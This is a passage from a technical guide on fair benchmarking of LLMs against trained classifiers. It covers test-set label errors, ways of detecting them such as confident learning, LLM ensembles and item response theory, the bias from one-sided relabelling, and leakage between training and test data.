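Automatic labelling rules produce even more regular errors. To predict whether a sentence is difficult to read, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?*, labelled every sentence from Wikipedia as complex and every sentence from Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children, as simple. This rule mislabels the many simple sentences in Wikipedia. A classifier could learn to recognise Wikipedia's style and score well on any test set labelled by the same rule, so they corrected their test sets by hand. Labels made by an LLM can inflate scores in the same way.

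Label errors can also come from an older dataset. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes how developers build new benchmarks from earlier ones and copy the labels, mistakes included. A classifier trained on the old dataset may then be tested against the same wrong labels in the new benchmark.

LLMs can repeat wrong labels too, particularly if their training data included the labelled test items. The same audit examined reward models, which score the quality of LLMs' answers. One matched 78% of the wrong labels the audit detected, compared with 38% for its peers. According to the audit, this is consistent with contamination or excessive tuning to the benchmark. On a test set with 5% wrong labels, a difference of that size in r would add 0.05 × (0.78 − 0.38), or 2 percentage points, to measured accuracy.

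### What happened when researchers corrected the labels

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), the best-known survey of label errors, examined ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged item. For the two largest datasets, workers reviewed only a sample of the flagged items. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers supported it.

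By this measure, 1.09% of the labels were wrong in 20 Newsgroups (forum posts sorted by topic), 2.90% in the IMDB film reviews and 3.90% in Amazon product reviews. The average over all ten datasets was at least 3.3%. These rates include many items on which no majority of the workers agreed on a new label, such as 552 of the 725 errors in IMDB, but they leave out errors the algorithm missed. In the photo collection ImageNet, the initial rate was 5.83%, but after experts checked a sample of unflagged images, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that it was closer to 20%.

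Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 image classifiers, all trained on ImageNet's original labels. Correcting the errors left the ranking largely unchanged on the full test set but nearly reversed it on the mislabelled images alone. On those images, NASNet, a large model, ranked first against the wrong labels but 29th against the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. They suggest that larger models may be better at learning the annotators' systematic mistakes.

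The method for finding the errors could explain part of this. For ImageNet, the algorithm relied on the predictions of another of the 34 models, ResNet-50, and these predictions had suggested every corrected label. ResNet-50 moved from 20th place to 2nd, and the closely related ResNet-18 may have benefited too. In any case, all 34 models were trained on the same labels, so the experiment provides little evidence about comparisons with an untrained system.

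*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a more recent study of image benchmarks, also found that correcting labels changed models' rankings less than their accuracies. On one sample, Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.90, so about 95% of model pairs kept their order.

On a text task with both LLMs and trained encoders, correcting the labels did change the winner. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, studied the task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. For "fields", the options include enclosed farmland and a battlefield. They took each system's answers on 4,861 items and scored them, unchanged, against three sets of labels: the original ones, a version that other researchers had corrected in 2022, and their own further correction. The accuracies (in %) were:

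| System | Original labels | Corrected in 2022 | Corrected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 82.2 | 88.1 | 90.7 |
| SANDWiCH, trained encoder | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 |
| ConSeC, trained encoder | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 |

SANDWiCH beats GPT-5.5 by 1.2 points with the original labels but loses to it by 10.4 points with the latest labels. GPT-5-mini, which trails SANDWiCH by 4.4 points with the original labels, also beats it with the latest ones.

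The last round of corrections changed 211 labels. It raised GPT-5.5's score by 3.8 points, or about 185 items, so GPT-5.5 had already given the new label on most of the 211 items. It lowered SANDWiCH's score by 0.9 points, or about 44 items, so SANDWiCH must have given the old label on about 44 more items than it gave the new one.

The selection of the 211 labels favoured GPT-5.5. Three lexicographers decided on the corrections, but they reviewed only labels that conflicted with the outputs of several differently configured GPT-5.5 runs, so any mistakes that GPT-5.5 shared with the labels remained uncorrected. This bias cannot explain the reversal, because the corrections from 2022 had already put GPT-5.5 ahead by 5.7 points. Claude Fable 5, which came out after the selection, also gained 3.3 points from the last round of corrections.

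Some of the corrected labels are also debatable. The lexicographers reached a Fleiss's kappa of only 0.537 on the difficult items, and they often disagreed because the dictionary separates senses that are hard to tell apart. Even after Philippov and colleagues merged such senses, SANDWiCH went from leading by 0.2 points with the original labels to trailing by 5.3 with the latest ones.

### Wrong labels in the training set

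Wrong labels in the training set can also make a trained baseline worse. They do not affect a zero-shot LLM, which does not use the training set. The measured difference then shifts in the LLM's favor, even if every label in the test set is correct.

Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, measured this on product listings from the online shop Flipkart, which belong to 351 categories. They replaced a share of the training labels with random other categories and left the test labels alone. They fine-tuned two encoders on the damaged labels. They also tested a method of their own, in which the LLM Qwen3-32B receives written rules for telling similar categories apart. Another step derives these rules from the training examples that the LLM got wrong, so this method uses the damaged labels too. The macro-F1 scores (in %) were as follows, with the score of a plain zero-shot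 prompt, which uses no training labels, repeated in each row:

| Wrong training labels | ModernBERT | RoBERTa | Qwen3-32B with rules | Qwen3-32B, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 80.0 | 81.7 | 76.7 | 65.5 |
| 10% | 68.4 | 67.4 | 73.4 | 65.5 |
| 20% | 60.0 | 61.0 | 72.1 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 41.8 | 40.9 | 70.1 | 65.5 |

RoBERTa's lead over the zero-shot LLM fell from 16.2 points to 1.9 when 10% of the labels were wrong, and it trailed by 4.5 points when 20% were wrong. The method with rules lost much less than the encoders, even though its rules came from the same faulty labels.

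In another experiment, an encoder withstood wrong labels much better. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned Laya, the small open Typed Decision Model, on 2,818 examples, mostly customer-support messages and tickets. They trained a TF-IDF classifier on the same examples and tested both on 1,065 items whose labels they left unchanged. Besides random errors, they tried patterned ones, in which each wrong label was the option that models trained on clean data most often confused with the right one. The accuracies (in %) were:

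| Wrong training labels | Fine-tuned Laya | TF-IDF classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.9 | 85.9 |
| 10%, random | 86.7 | 82.8 |
| 20%, random | 83.5 | 79.1 |
| 20%, patterned | 79.4 | 75.8 |
| 40%, random | 78.1 | 66.4 |

Without fine-tuning, Laya scored 69.4%. The TF-IDF classifier easily beat this when its training labels were clean, but fell below it when 40% were wrong. Wrong labels can also change a comparison between two trained systems. Fine-tuned Laya and the TF-IDF classifier were about equal with clean labels, but Laya was 4.4 points ahead with 20% random errors in the labels.

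Patterned errors lowered Laya's score by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as the same number of random errors. Random errors partly cancel out because they push the classifier in different directions, but from patterned errors it learns a consistent wrong rule. A test set with the same pattern of errors would hide part of this loss, because predictions that follow the wrong rule would be counted as correct.

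Khan and Misri's results come from messages that an LLM wrote and labelled, and each result for Laya with wrong labels is from a single training run. With 20% random errors, their encoder lost 3.4 points, while Gupta and colleagues' encoders lost about 20. Flipkart's 351 categories averaged only about 35 training examples each, and macro-F1 weights all categories equally, whatever their size, which may explain much of the difference. The share of wrong labels alone is a poor predictor of how much a baseline's score will fall.

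Artificial errors may also be milder than real ones. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Zhu and colleagues, who found that BERT withstood artificial label errors but did much worse with realistic ones that depended on the content of the text. The 2026 paper also shows that fine-tuned LLMs are vulnerable to flipped labels when classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Qwen2-0.5B's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 90.7% with 20% of the training labels flipped and to 57.7% with 40%. The larger Llama-2-7B fell from 94.1% to 85.1% with 40% flipped. However, it scored 95.1% with 30% flipped, which suggests that the individual figures are not very reliable.

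Khallaf and Sharoff's experiment shows how hard it can be to tell the effect of wrong labels from other problems. Trained on English sentences labelled by their source, multilingual BERT had an AUC of 0.52. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random complex sentence above a random simple one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. After they removed sentences that looked mislabelled, the AUC rose to 0.92. On the larger French set, the AUC was already 0.92 before filtering and rose only to 0.94. But one of the successful English filters removed less than 1% of the sentences, which seems too few to have repaired the labels. The first training run may have failed, with BERT labelling nearly everything complex because complex sentences outnumbered simple ones by 15 to 1.

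When an LLM supplies the training labels, its mistakes can hold the baseline down to the LLM's own level. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, had LLMs mark names and technical terms in the training texts of four datasets, then fine-tuned smaller models on the result. The F1 scores (in %) on human-labelled test texts were:

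| Dataset | Smaller model, clean labels | Smaller model, LLM's labels | LLM, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoiseBench | 94.8 | 84.4 | 83.5 |
| BC5CDR | 85.4 | 71.2 | 74.2 |
| OntoNotes | 82.0 | 65.5 | 66.2 |
| Wikigold | 79.7 | 70.3 | 73.4 |

With clean training labels, the smaller models beat the LLMs by 6 to 16 points, but the two kinds of system look about equally good if you see only the last two columns.

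When wrong training labels make a baseline less accurate, a clean test set correctly measures that lower accuracy. If the developer has no better labels and no budget for new ones, the LLM's lead is the relevant result. That lead does not show that LLMs are better at the task than encoders. To test that, the developer has to correct some of the training labels and retrain the baseline.

Philippov and colleagues had LLMs relabel the standard training collection for choosing word senses, then retrained three older encoders without changing their design. Relabelling closed about half of the roughly ten-point gap between the best trained systems and the leading LLMs. A newer encoder trained only on the relabelled collection scored 90.5% on the latest test labels, against 95.6% for GPT-5.5. It costs about $0.13 per million items to run, while GPT-5.5 costs $10,700. The encoder's score may be somewhat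 inflated, because GPT-5.5 helped relabel the training data and choose which test labels to correct.

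## Finding and correcting wrong labels without favouring one system

Experts could find most label errors by relabelling the whole test set, but few projects can afford that. Philippov and colleagues considered it too expensive for the 4,917 items of their word-sense test, so they used models to pick 363 for three lexicographers to review. Most corrections of published datasets are similar, in that a program ranks the labels by how doubtful they look and people check the top of the list. Errors that the program misses stay in the test set. If it makes the same mistakes as one of the compared systems, wrong labels that match those mistakes still count in that system's favour.

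### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a method that needs only the recorded labels and a classifier that returns probabilities:

1. Divide the labelled items into four parts. Train the classifier on three of them and compute class probabilities for the fourth, then rotate until every item has probabilities from a classifier that never saw its label.
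2. For each class, average the probability of that class over all the items that carry its label. The average is the threshold for the class.
3. For each item, find the classes whose thresholds its probabilities reach, and take the most probable of these. If it is not the recorded label, the item is a suspect.
4. Rank the suspects by the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other class, lowest first.

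The thresholds matter when one class is rare. Suppose the messages labelled as threats have an average threat probability of only 0.40, while those labelled harmless have an average harmless probability of 0.97. A message labelled harmless with a threat probability of 0.45 is a suspect because 0.45 exceeds 0.40, even though the classifier's most probable answer is still "harmless". A message labelled as a threat with a harmless probability of 0.65 is not a suspect, because that much doubt is normal for this classifier and 0.65 is far below 0.97. Flagging every label that differs from the classifier's top answer would miss the first message and flag the second.

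Step 1 uses rotation because a large network can memorise its training labels. Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, suggest that networks memorise wrong labels when these make up only 5% to 10% of the data. The network then gives a memorised wrong label a high probability, so the label looks correct.

Rotation doesn't help against errors that follow a pattern. If annotators filed login problems under "password" throughout, the classifier learns this mistake from three parts of the data and confidently repeats it in the fourth. The method's mathematical guarantees assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, but here it also depends on the text. In the previous section's example of 1,000 items, the baseline repeated 70 of the 100 wrong labels. A detector of the same design, trained on the same kind of labels, would probably miss most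 of those 70, which are the errors that inflate the baseline's score.

Northcutt and colleagues later applied the method to ten test sets. For 20 Newsgroups, the detector was a bag-of-words classifier, and crowd workers rejected 82 of the 93 labels it flagged. For IMDB, they rejected 725 of the 1,310 flagged labels. On ImageNet, experts found errors in 41% of a sample of flagged images and 16% of a sample of unflagged ones. Since 89% of the images were unflagged, the flagged ones contained only about a quarter of all the errors.

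### Confident disagreement by several LLMs

LLMs can also detect wrong labels, and they need no training on the labels to do so. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, tested this on four datasets from TRUE, a benchmark whose labels show whether a source text supports everything in a generated text. They drew 160 test items from each dataset and gave GPT-4 and PaLM2 four differently worded prompts. From each answer they took the probabilities of "consistent" and "inconsistent", then averaged these over models and prompts. When the average favoured a different label from the recorded one, two of the researchers judged the item independently, without seeing either label, and then discussed their differences.

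| Dataset | LLMs disagreed with the label | Label wrong, according to the experts | Lower bound for the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

These shares imply about 84 wrong labels among 182 disagreements, so the experts upheld the recorded label more often than they rejected it. When the LLMs' confidence exceeded 95%, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. Confidence is therefore a good way to order a review, but automatically replacing those labels would still have overwritten many correct ones.

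Nahum and colleagues then scored nine systems against the original and the corrected labels. The LLMs were zero-shot. The other two systems were encoders that the researchers had fine-tuned on other items from the same datasets, with uncorrected labels. One was plain DeBERTa-v3, and the other, which they call the NLI model, was a DeBERTa-v3 that had first learned from data on whether one sentence follows from another. The ranks go by AUC:

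| System | Rank | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 → 1 | 0.81 → 0.93 | 73% → 83% |
| NLI model (encoder) | 1 → 2 | 0.93 → 0.91 | 87% → 87% |
| PaLM2 | 6 → 3 | 0.81 → 0.91 | 71% → 81% |
| GPT-4o | 4 → 4 | 0.81 → 0.91 | 74% → 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 → 5 | 0.81 → 0.91 | 70% → 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7 → 6 | 0.75 → 0.86 | 52% → 55% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 8 → 7 | 0.75 → 0.85 | 62% → 68% |
| DeBERTa-v3 (encoder) | 2 → 8 | 0.84 → 0.80 | 76% → 73% |
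| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 9 → 9 | 0.73 → 0.82 | 66% → 72% |

Every LLM gained from the correction, but neither encoder did. The gains look slightly larger in the ranks than they were, because four LLMs had started tied at 0.81. The NLI model still had the highest accuracy afterwards, 4 points ahead of GPT-4.

The models are old, but the mechanism does not depend on their age. Because there are only two classes, the changes in accuracy show how many of the 84 corrected items each system had given the old label. GPT-4 must have given it to about 10 of them, and DeBERTa-v3 to about 52. Nahum and colleagues think DeBERTa-v3 had learned from its training labels that consistent texts were rarer than they really are. It called 35% of the items whose labels did not change consistent, when 36% were, and 36% of the corrected items consistent, when 58% were.

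The design of the review also helped the LLMs. The experts saw only the items on which GPT-4 and PaLM2, taken together, disagreed with the label. The corrections could therefore only raise the pair's combined score, and any wrong label that the pair agreed with stayed in. If DeBERTa-v3 answered such an item correctly, it was marked wrong on both versions of the test. GPT-4o and the two Mistral models also improved, although they were not used to select items, so the selection probably does not explain the whole shift. But LLMs share many of their errors, and we cannot tell from this experiment how large the shift would have been if the experts had also reviewed the encoders' disagreements with the labels.

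Contamination can make an LLM detector miss wrong labels in the same way that learned patterns make confident learning miss them. Nahum and colleagues point out that an LLM that had memorised these datasets would tend to reproduce the wrong labels instead of flagging them.

### Item response theory

When many models have answered the same items, their strength becomes useful evidence. On a sound item, stronger models match the label more often than weaker ones. On a mislabelled item, it is often the weaker models that match it. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams, describes both cases with one curve:

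P(a model matches the label) = c + (d − c) × σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b the item's difficulty, and a how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, so c is the chance that a very weak model matches the label and d the chance that an extremely strong one does. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, the audit from May 2026 that exposed one reward model's habit of repeating wrong labels, used the curve on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. The procedure was:

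1. Collect the answers of 114 models. Set aside the items that all the generative models answered alike and those without a clear most common answer.
2. Estimate each model's ability from the items on which generally better models did better.
3. Keep the abilities fixed and fit the curve to each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0.
4. Flag the item if the curve with d = 0 fits better, and rank the flagged items by how much better.

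This flagged 874 items, of which 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Excluding items without a single best answer, 95% of the 200 highest-ranked were mislabelled.

These figures depend on another LLM, GPT-5.4, which decided which labels were wrong after reading strong models' arguments on both sides. People inspected only some of the items. If strong models share a misconception, it can cause the method to flag a correct label and GPT-5.4 to confirm the flag. The audit's results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, show how this might happen. The method flagged 6 of 165 questions whose answers independent experts had validated. On those 6, weak models had answered almost at random, while strong models had converged on the same tempting alternative.

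The method also needs many models. With all 114, 98% of the 100 highest-ranked items were mislabelled, compared with 90% with 29 models, 85% with 15 and 71% with 7. A developer with fewer models can instead count how many of the strongest ones reject each label. Counting the ten strongest in the full panel gave 89%.

In a classification test set, this method and LLM ensembles can also flag labels that follow an unwritten convention among the annotators. Strong LLMs that have never seen the convention will all reject these labels, just as they would reject errors. Both methods would probably flag most of the 150 posts under "Incitement to Violence" that contain no call to violence. Reviewers need the codebook, and sometimes a decision from the person who will use the classifier.

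| Detector | Wrong labels it tends to miss | Sound labels it tends to flag |
|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | Errors in a pattern that its classifier has learned | Unusual examples of a class |
| Ensemble of LLMs | Errors that the LLMs share or have memorised | Labels that follow an unwritten convention |
| Item response theory | Errors that the strong models share | Hard items with a tempting wrong answer, and labels that follow an unwritten convention |

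### What one-sided relabelling does to the score

Suppose the developer of the 1,000-item test set has reviewers check every label that differs from the LLM's prediction, and the reviewers make no mistakes. Of the 150 labels they check, 70 are correct and 80 are wrong. The review corrects those 80 but misses another 20 wrong labels, because the LLM predicted the same wrong label for those items.

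The LLM now scores 830 + 80 + 20 = 930, or 93.0%. The last 20 are mistakes that count as correct answers. The baseline repeated 70% of the wrong labels. If that rate holds for these 20, it matches 14 of them and is right on 24 of the 80 corrected items. Its score is then 860 + 24 + 14 = 898, or 89.8%. The LLM's measured lead is 3.2 points, but its true lead is 2.0.

| Items reviewed | LLM | Baseline | LLM's lead |
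|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 93.0% | −8.0 |
| The 150 on which the LLM disagreed with the label | 93.0% | 89.8% | 3.2 |
| The 70 on which the baseline disagreed with the label | 86.8% | 96.0% | −9.2 |
| All on which either disagreed with the label | 92.4% | 90.4% | 2.0 |
| True accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% | 2.0 |

Correcting the wrong labels that the LLM disputed brought the result much closer to the truth and put the right system ahead, but it overstated that system's lead. The size of this bias depends on how many of the 20 remaining label errors the baseline also repeats. If it repeated all 20, the measured lead would be correct, and if it repeated none, the measured lead would be 6 points. In this example, reviewing only the labels the baseline disputed is worse than reviewing none, because it corrects the 30 errors that had lowered the baseline's score and leaves the 70 that had raised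 it.

The review by Philippov and colleagues was one-sided in this way. An item went to the lexicographers only if at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disputed its label. SANDWiCH helped to grade how suspect a label was, but its disagreement alone could not send an item to review. The researchers write that the corrections give LLMs a "structural tailwind", which they did not subtract from the scores.

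### Reviewing both systems' disagreements

The bias disappears when people review every item on which either system disagrees with the label. On the remaining items, both systems gave the recorded label, so both are right or both are wrong. In the example, the 14 wrong labels that remain after this review raise both scores by 1.4 points and leave the gap at 2.0. This also holds with more than two classes, but only for accuracy. F1, precision and recall also depend on how many items each class contains, so wrong labels that both systems repeat can still affect the difference in those scores.

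If the two systems share 10 of their mistakes on correctly labelled items, the two-sided review covers 186 items instead of 150. A weak system can add many more. In the final word-sense test of 4,861 items, SANDWiCH disagreed with the 2022 labels on about 680 items and GPT-5.5 on about 400. A two-sided review would have covered between about 680 and 1,080 items, while the lexicographers reviewed 363. If that is too many to review, the developer can review a random half of each system's disagreements and count each reviewed item twice.

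A third system added later may be right on some of the 14 items that the first two both got wrong, and it will lose points for them because their labels are still wrong. Its disagreements with the corrected labels need the same review before anyone compares it with the other two.

The review itself can go as follows:

1. Finish both systems and store their answers to the test items.
2. List every item on which either answer differs from the recorded label.
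3. Add a random sample of the items on which both answers match it.
4. Shuffle everything and give it to at least two reviewers who did not make the original labels. They work blind, as the annotators did, and the recorded label is hidden from them too.
5. Apply a rule written before the review began, sending unresolved items to an adjudicator if the rule provides for one.
6. Keep the old labels, and score both systems on the old and the new version.

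The sample in step 3 stops reviewers from assuming that every item they see is suspicious, and it measures what the review has missed. *WhoSaidIt* used a partial version of this approach, re-annotating roughly one item on which an LLM agreed with the original label for every two on which it disagreed.

Hiding the labels completely is difficult. Philippov and colleagues concealed the recorded sense and the models' choices, but because some words have long lists of senses, their interface highlighted those that either source had considered plausible. They told the lexicographers that a highlight was not a hint, but concede that the highlighting may still have influenced the answers. In the survey by Northcutt and colleagues, crowd workers chose between the recorded label, the detector's suggestion, both and neither. On ImageNet images that experts also reviewed, a majority of the workers accepted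 the suggestion as the correct label in 24.7% of cases, while the experts did so in 17.7% and chose "neither" more often. The experts also spent 67 seconds on each image and the workers 5, so the workers' haste may explain the difference as well as the influence of the suggestion does.

Reviewers also have to be more accurate than the people who made the labels. Nahum and colleagues hired lightly screened crowd workers to judge 400 of their items. The workers' agreement was close to chance (Fleiss's kappa of 0.07), so their corrections would have added errors.

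### Estimating what is left

In the example, both systems match the label on the remaining 814 items. Suppose the developer adds a random 200 of them to the review and the reviewers find 3 wrong labels, or 1.5%. The Clopper-Pearson method, which Nahum and colleagues used for their lower bounds, computes an exact interval for a share from a small count. Here the 95% interval is 0.3% to 4.3%. At those rates, the 614 unreviewed items contain between 2 and 27 wrong labels. A finite population correction would narrow this range slightly, because the sample comes from only 814 items.

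If reviewers found no errors in a sample of 200 labels, the upper confidence limit on the error rate would still be 1.8%. That limit is valid only if the reviewers are right, so it does not account for any misunderstanding they share with the original annotators.

### Correct, drop or mark

Without a fixed rule, a developer who knows which system benefits can settle each doubtful item in its favour, perhaps without noticing. A workable rule for three reviewers is:

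| Verdict | Action |
|---|---|
| At least two choose the recorded label | Keep it |
| At least two choose the same other label | Correct it |
| No two agree, or at least two find that the codebook supports several labels | Keep the item and mark it as ambiguous |
| The text is unreadable or incomplete | Drop the item for both systems |

The correction rule should specify how many of the three reviewers must reject a label before it changes, because this threshold can favour one system. Requiring all three to reject it leaves the old labels on doubtful items, which helps a baseline trained on similar labels. If one objection is enough, those items tend to move towards the LLM's answers. A majority is a reasonable compromise, but the threshold has to be set before anyone sees the new scores.

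Dropping items can also favour a system. Philippov and colleagues kept a sense when at least two of the three lexicographers chose it. They removed 27 items that at least two lexicographers found unanswerable and 29 on which all three chose different senses. Most of the GPT-5.5 versions had disputed the recorded label on all 56 items. Removing them therefore deleted up to 56 answers that would have counted against GPT-5.5, whether or not those answers were good, which could raise its score by about one percentage point. Marking such items instead of removing them lets readers see the result with and without them.

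If reviewers change the labels on several similar messages, such as ones that quote song lyrics, the annotators probably misread a rule, and similar messages that nobody flagged may have the same error. The developer should then search the whole test set for messages of that kind and have them all relabelled, including those on which both systems match the label.

The training set is likely to contain the same errors, which make the baseline less accurate. Nahum and colleagues removed the training items whose labels the LLMs confidently disputed, or switched those labels to the LLMs' answer, and then fine-tuned the encoders again. When the LLMs' confidence was high, both repairs improved the encoders' performance, by up to 4%, and switching worked better than removing. Switching the same number of labels at random did not help. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because the LLMs that repaired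 the training labels had also chosen which test labels the experts would review. Switching labels also teaches the baseline any mistakes that the LLMs make consistently. For comparing the baseline with an LLM, it is safer to have people relabel the disputed training items under the same codebook.

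## Separating training, tuning and test data

A comparison is unfair if one of the systems was trained or tuned on the test items, even if the labels are correct. A classical baseline's training set may contain the test items word for word, or other texts from the same conversations. These leaks favour the baseline, and any LLM fine-tuned on the same texts, over a zero-shot LLM, which does not use the training set. An LLM's original training data may also have included the test items, which calls for other checks. More often, though, an LLM gains an advantage when a developer chooses its prompt by comparing test scores.

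| Leak | Sign | Check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same text in training and test | The baseline does far better on repeated texts than on others | Compare hashes, overlapping phrases and embeddings | Remove the copies from the training set and retrain |
| Texts by the same writer, or about the same patient or thread, on both sides | Scores drop on writers the baseline has not met | Count the identifiers that occur on both sides | Put everything from one writer, patient or thread on one side |
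| Training texts later than test texts | Scores drop when the split follows the dates | Compare the latest training date with the earliest test date | Train on older texts and test on the newest |
| Preprocessing fitted on all the data | The pipeline beats chance on shuffled labels | Shuffle the labels and rerun every step | Fit every step on the training set alone |
| Markings that reveal the label | A classifier does well without the text | Train a classifier on the suspected marking only | Delete the marking or make it the same for all classes |

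### Repeated bug reports

Kanatov and colleagues took their Eclipse bug reports from a public collection of two files, one of which copies part of the other. The standard loading program joins the files, which leaves 60,000 repeated rows. The sampling script drew 5,000 rows for each severity level, but the collection had only 4,778 different "Trivial" reports, so the sample had to include duplicates. After the split, 319 of the 4,000 test reports (8%) had the same text as a training report.

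Every system classified the same 2,000 test reports. For 159 of these, the text and label also occurred in the training set:

| System | Right on the 159 | Right on the others | Macro-F1, all 2,000 | Macro-F1 without the 159 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 87% | 44% | 0.476 | 0.445 |
| Random forest | 86% | 46% | 0.483 | 0.455 |
| CodeBERT | 68% | 50% | 0.518 | 0.508 |
| Qwen 2.5, fine-tuned | 66% | 51% | 0.485 | 0.478 |
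| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 56% | 52% | 0.526 | 0.524 |

XGBoost and random forest, which combine hundreds of decision trees, gained about 40 points on repeated reports, while Llama gained only 4. Not all of the tree models' gain is memorisation, because more than half of the repeats in the full test set are "Trivial" reports, which the word-count classifiers probably label more accurately anyway. But the tree models had trained on only 126 of the 159 reports, which makes their gain look smaller than it was.

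A leak raises a system's accuracy by roughly the share of repeated items times the gain on them. This is 3.4 points for XGBoost (8% of 43 points) and 0.3 for Llama. Removing the leak therefore changed the ranking little. Llama and CodeBERT stayed first and second, and the zero-shot LLMs, whose scores moved by at most 0.003, stayed last. Fine-tuned Qwen went from just behind logistic regression to just ahead of it. But Llama's lead over XGBoost grew from 5.0 to 7.9 points, so a study that compared only those two would have understated the LLM's advantage by more than a third.

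### Finding the copies

The search can go from cheap methods to expensive ones:

1. **Hashing.** A program lower-cases each text, strips punctuation and spacing, and computes a hash, a short code that is the same for identical texts. The stripping matters. The makers of DiverseVul, a dataset of program code, had removed duplicates by hash without it, and Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, still found copies of 3.3% of its vulnerable test functions in the training set.
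2. **N-gram overlap.** The program cuts each text into overlapping runs of n words and divides the number of runs that two texts share by the number of different runs in both together. The result is the Jaccard similarity. A method called MinHash estimates it without comparing every pair.
3. **Embeddings.** A model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This can find paraphrases.
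4. **Human judgement.** People look at pairs with different similarities and decide where to set the threshold.

The last step is necessary because published thresholds do not carry over from one kind of text to another. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) uses runs of 5 tokens and a Jaccard threshold of 0.8, *INFUSER* (2026) uses runs of 13 words and the same threshold, and *TuneAhead* (2026) gives 0.9 as an example for sets of single tokens. All three rules would miss an obvious copy of the message "Your order 4471 has shipped and will arrive on Tuesday before noon" in which only the order number differs. The two messages share 5 of 11 five-word runs, for a similarity of 0.45, and 11 of 13 single words, for a similarity of 0.85. Neither is long enough to contain a 13-word run.

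To set the threshold, two people can judge whether the texts in a pair are versions of the same message, using 50 pairs from each 0.1-wide band of similarity between 0.4 and 1.0. The threshold should be fairly low, because a missed copy inflates the baseline's score, while a false match removes only one training text. If it is too low, however, it will remove ordinary complaints about late parcels just because they resemble each other, and the baseline should learn from these.

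It is best to remove copies of test texts from the training set and leave the test set as it was sampled. Iqbal and colleagues did this for all five of their datasets, but Kanatov and colleagues could not do it without retraining. Copies within the test set don't leak anything, but they make one text count twice. If two copies have different labels, someone has to find out which is right. In the Eclipse collection, 41 descriptions appear under several bug numbers with conflicting severities.

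Removing copies also shrinks the training set, which can lower a score by itself. In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from memorisation in programs that learn from human ratings to score image captions. The training set of one collection, Spica, contained 68.4% of the ratings in the test set of another, Polaris. They trained the programs with and without the copies, then compared the change in score on copied test items with the change on items whose images were new. Losing useful data would lower both scores, while losing memorised answers would lower only the score on copied items. The copies helped a program called Pearl only on the copied items, and the benefit grew with every pass through the training data. For another program, DENEB, the copies added less than a point.

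Comparing repeated test items with the rest, without retraining, is less reliable because the two groups may differ in difficulty. Of the 1,076 test texts in HWU64, a set of voice commands, 614 also occur in another dataset, MASSIVE. Iqbal and colleagues found that every system scored 2.2 to 5.9 points lower on the remaining 462. Even a TF-IDF classifier trained only on HWU64 scored lower on them, so the remaining texts must be harder.

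Some repetition belongs in the test data. If customers keep sending the same form letter, a classifier that has memorised it will also classify it correctly in use, so removing every copy would underestimate its accuracy. Splitting the data by date keeps this repetition but excludes rows that were duplicated only by a faulty file. If the source of the repeats is unclear, the developer can report scores with and without them.

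### Related texts and later texts

Two texts can have the same answer even if they have no wording in common. Developers had closed 2,673 of the 20,000 sampled Eclipse reports as duplicates because another report already covered the same bug. No hash will match two users' descriptions of one crash. Embeddings may, but an identifier for the bug, conversation or patient, if one exists, is a better guide to which texts belong together. Ding and colleagues found the same problem in code, where programmers often fix several functions in the same way and commit the changes together. Random splits had put some of these functions in the training set and others in the test set.

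Whether to separate such groups depends on how the classifier will be used. A hospital that will apply it to new patients should keep all of each patient's records on one side of the split. A firm that will keep filtering messages from the same customers can have a customer's messages on both sides, because what the baseline learns about their habits will also help it after deployment. The firm should still keep each conversation on one side.

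A random split also lets a system train on code newer than the code it is tested on. Ding and colleagues point out that the repaired version of a function can land in the training set and the older, faulty version in the test set. They sorted their functions by commit date, used the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for validation and the newest 10% for testing, and kept all functions from the same commit in one set. The cutoff must also apply to anything an LLM can look up. In *VulInstruct* (2025), an LLM consults a store of earlier cases, and the researchers limited the store's 1,338 pairs of functions to flaws disclosed before the test period.

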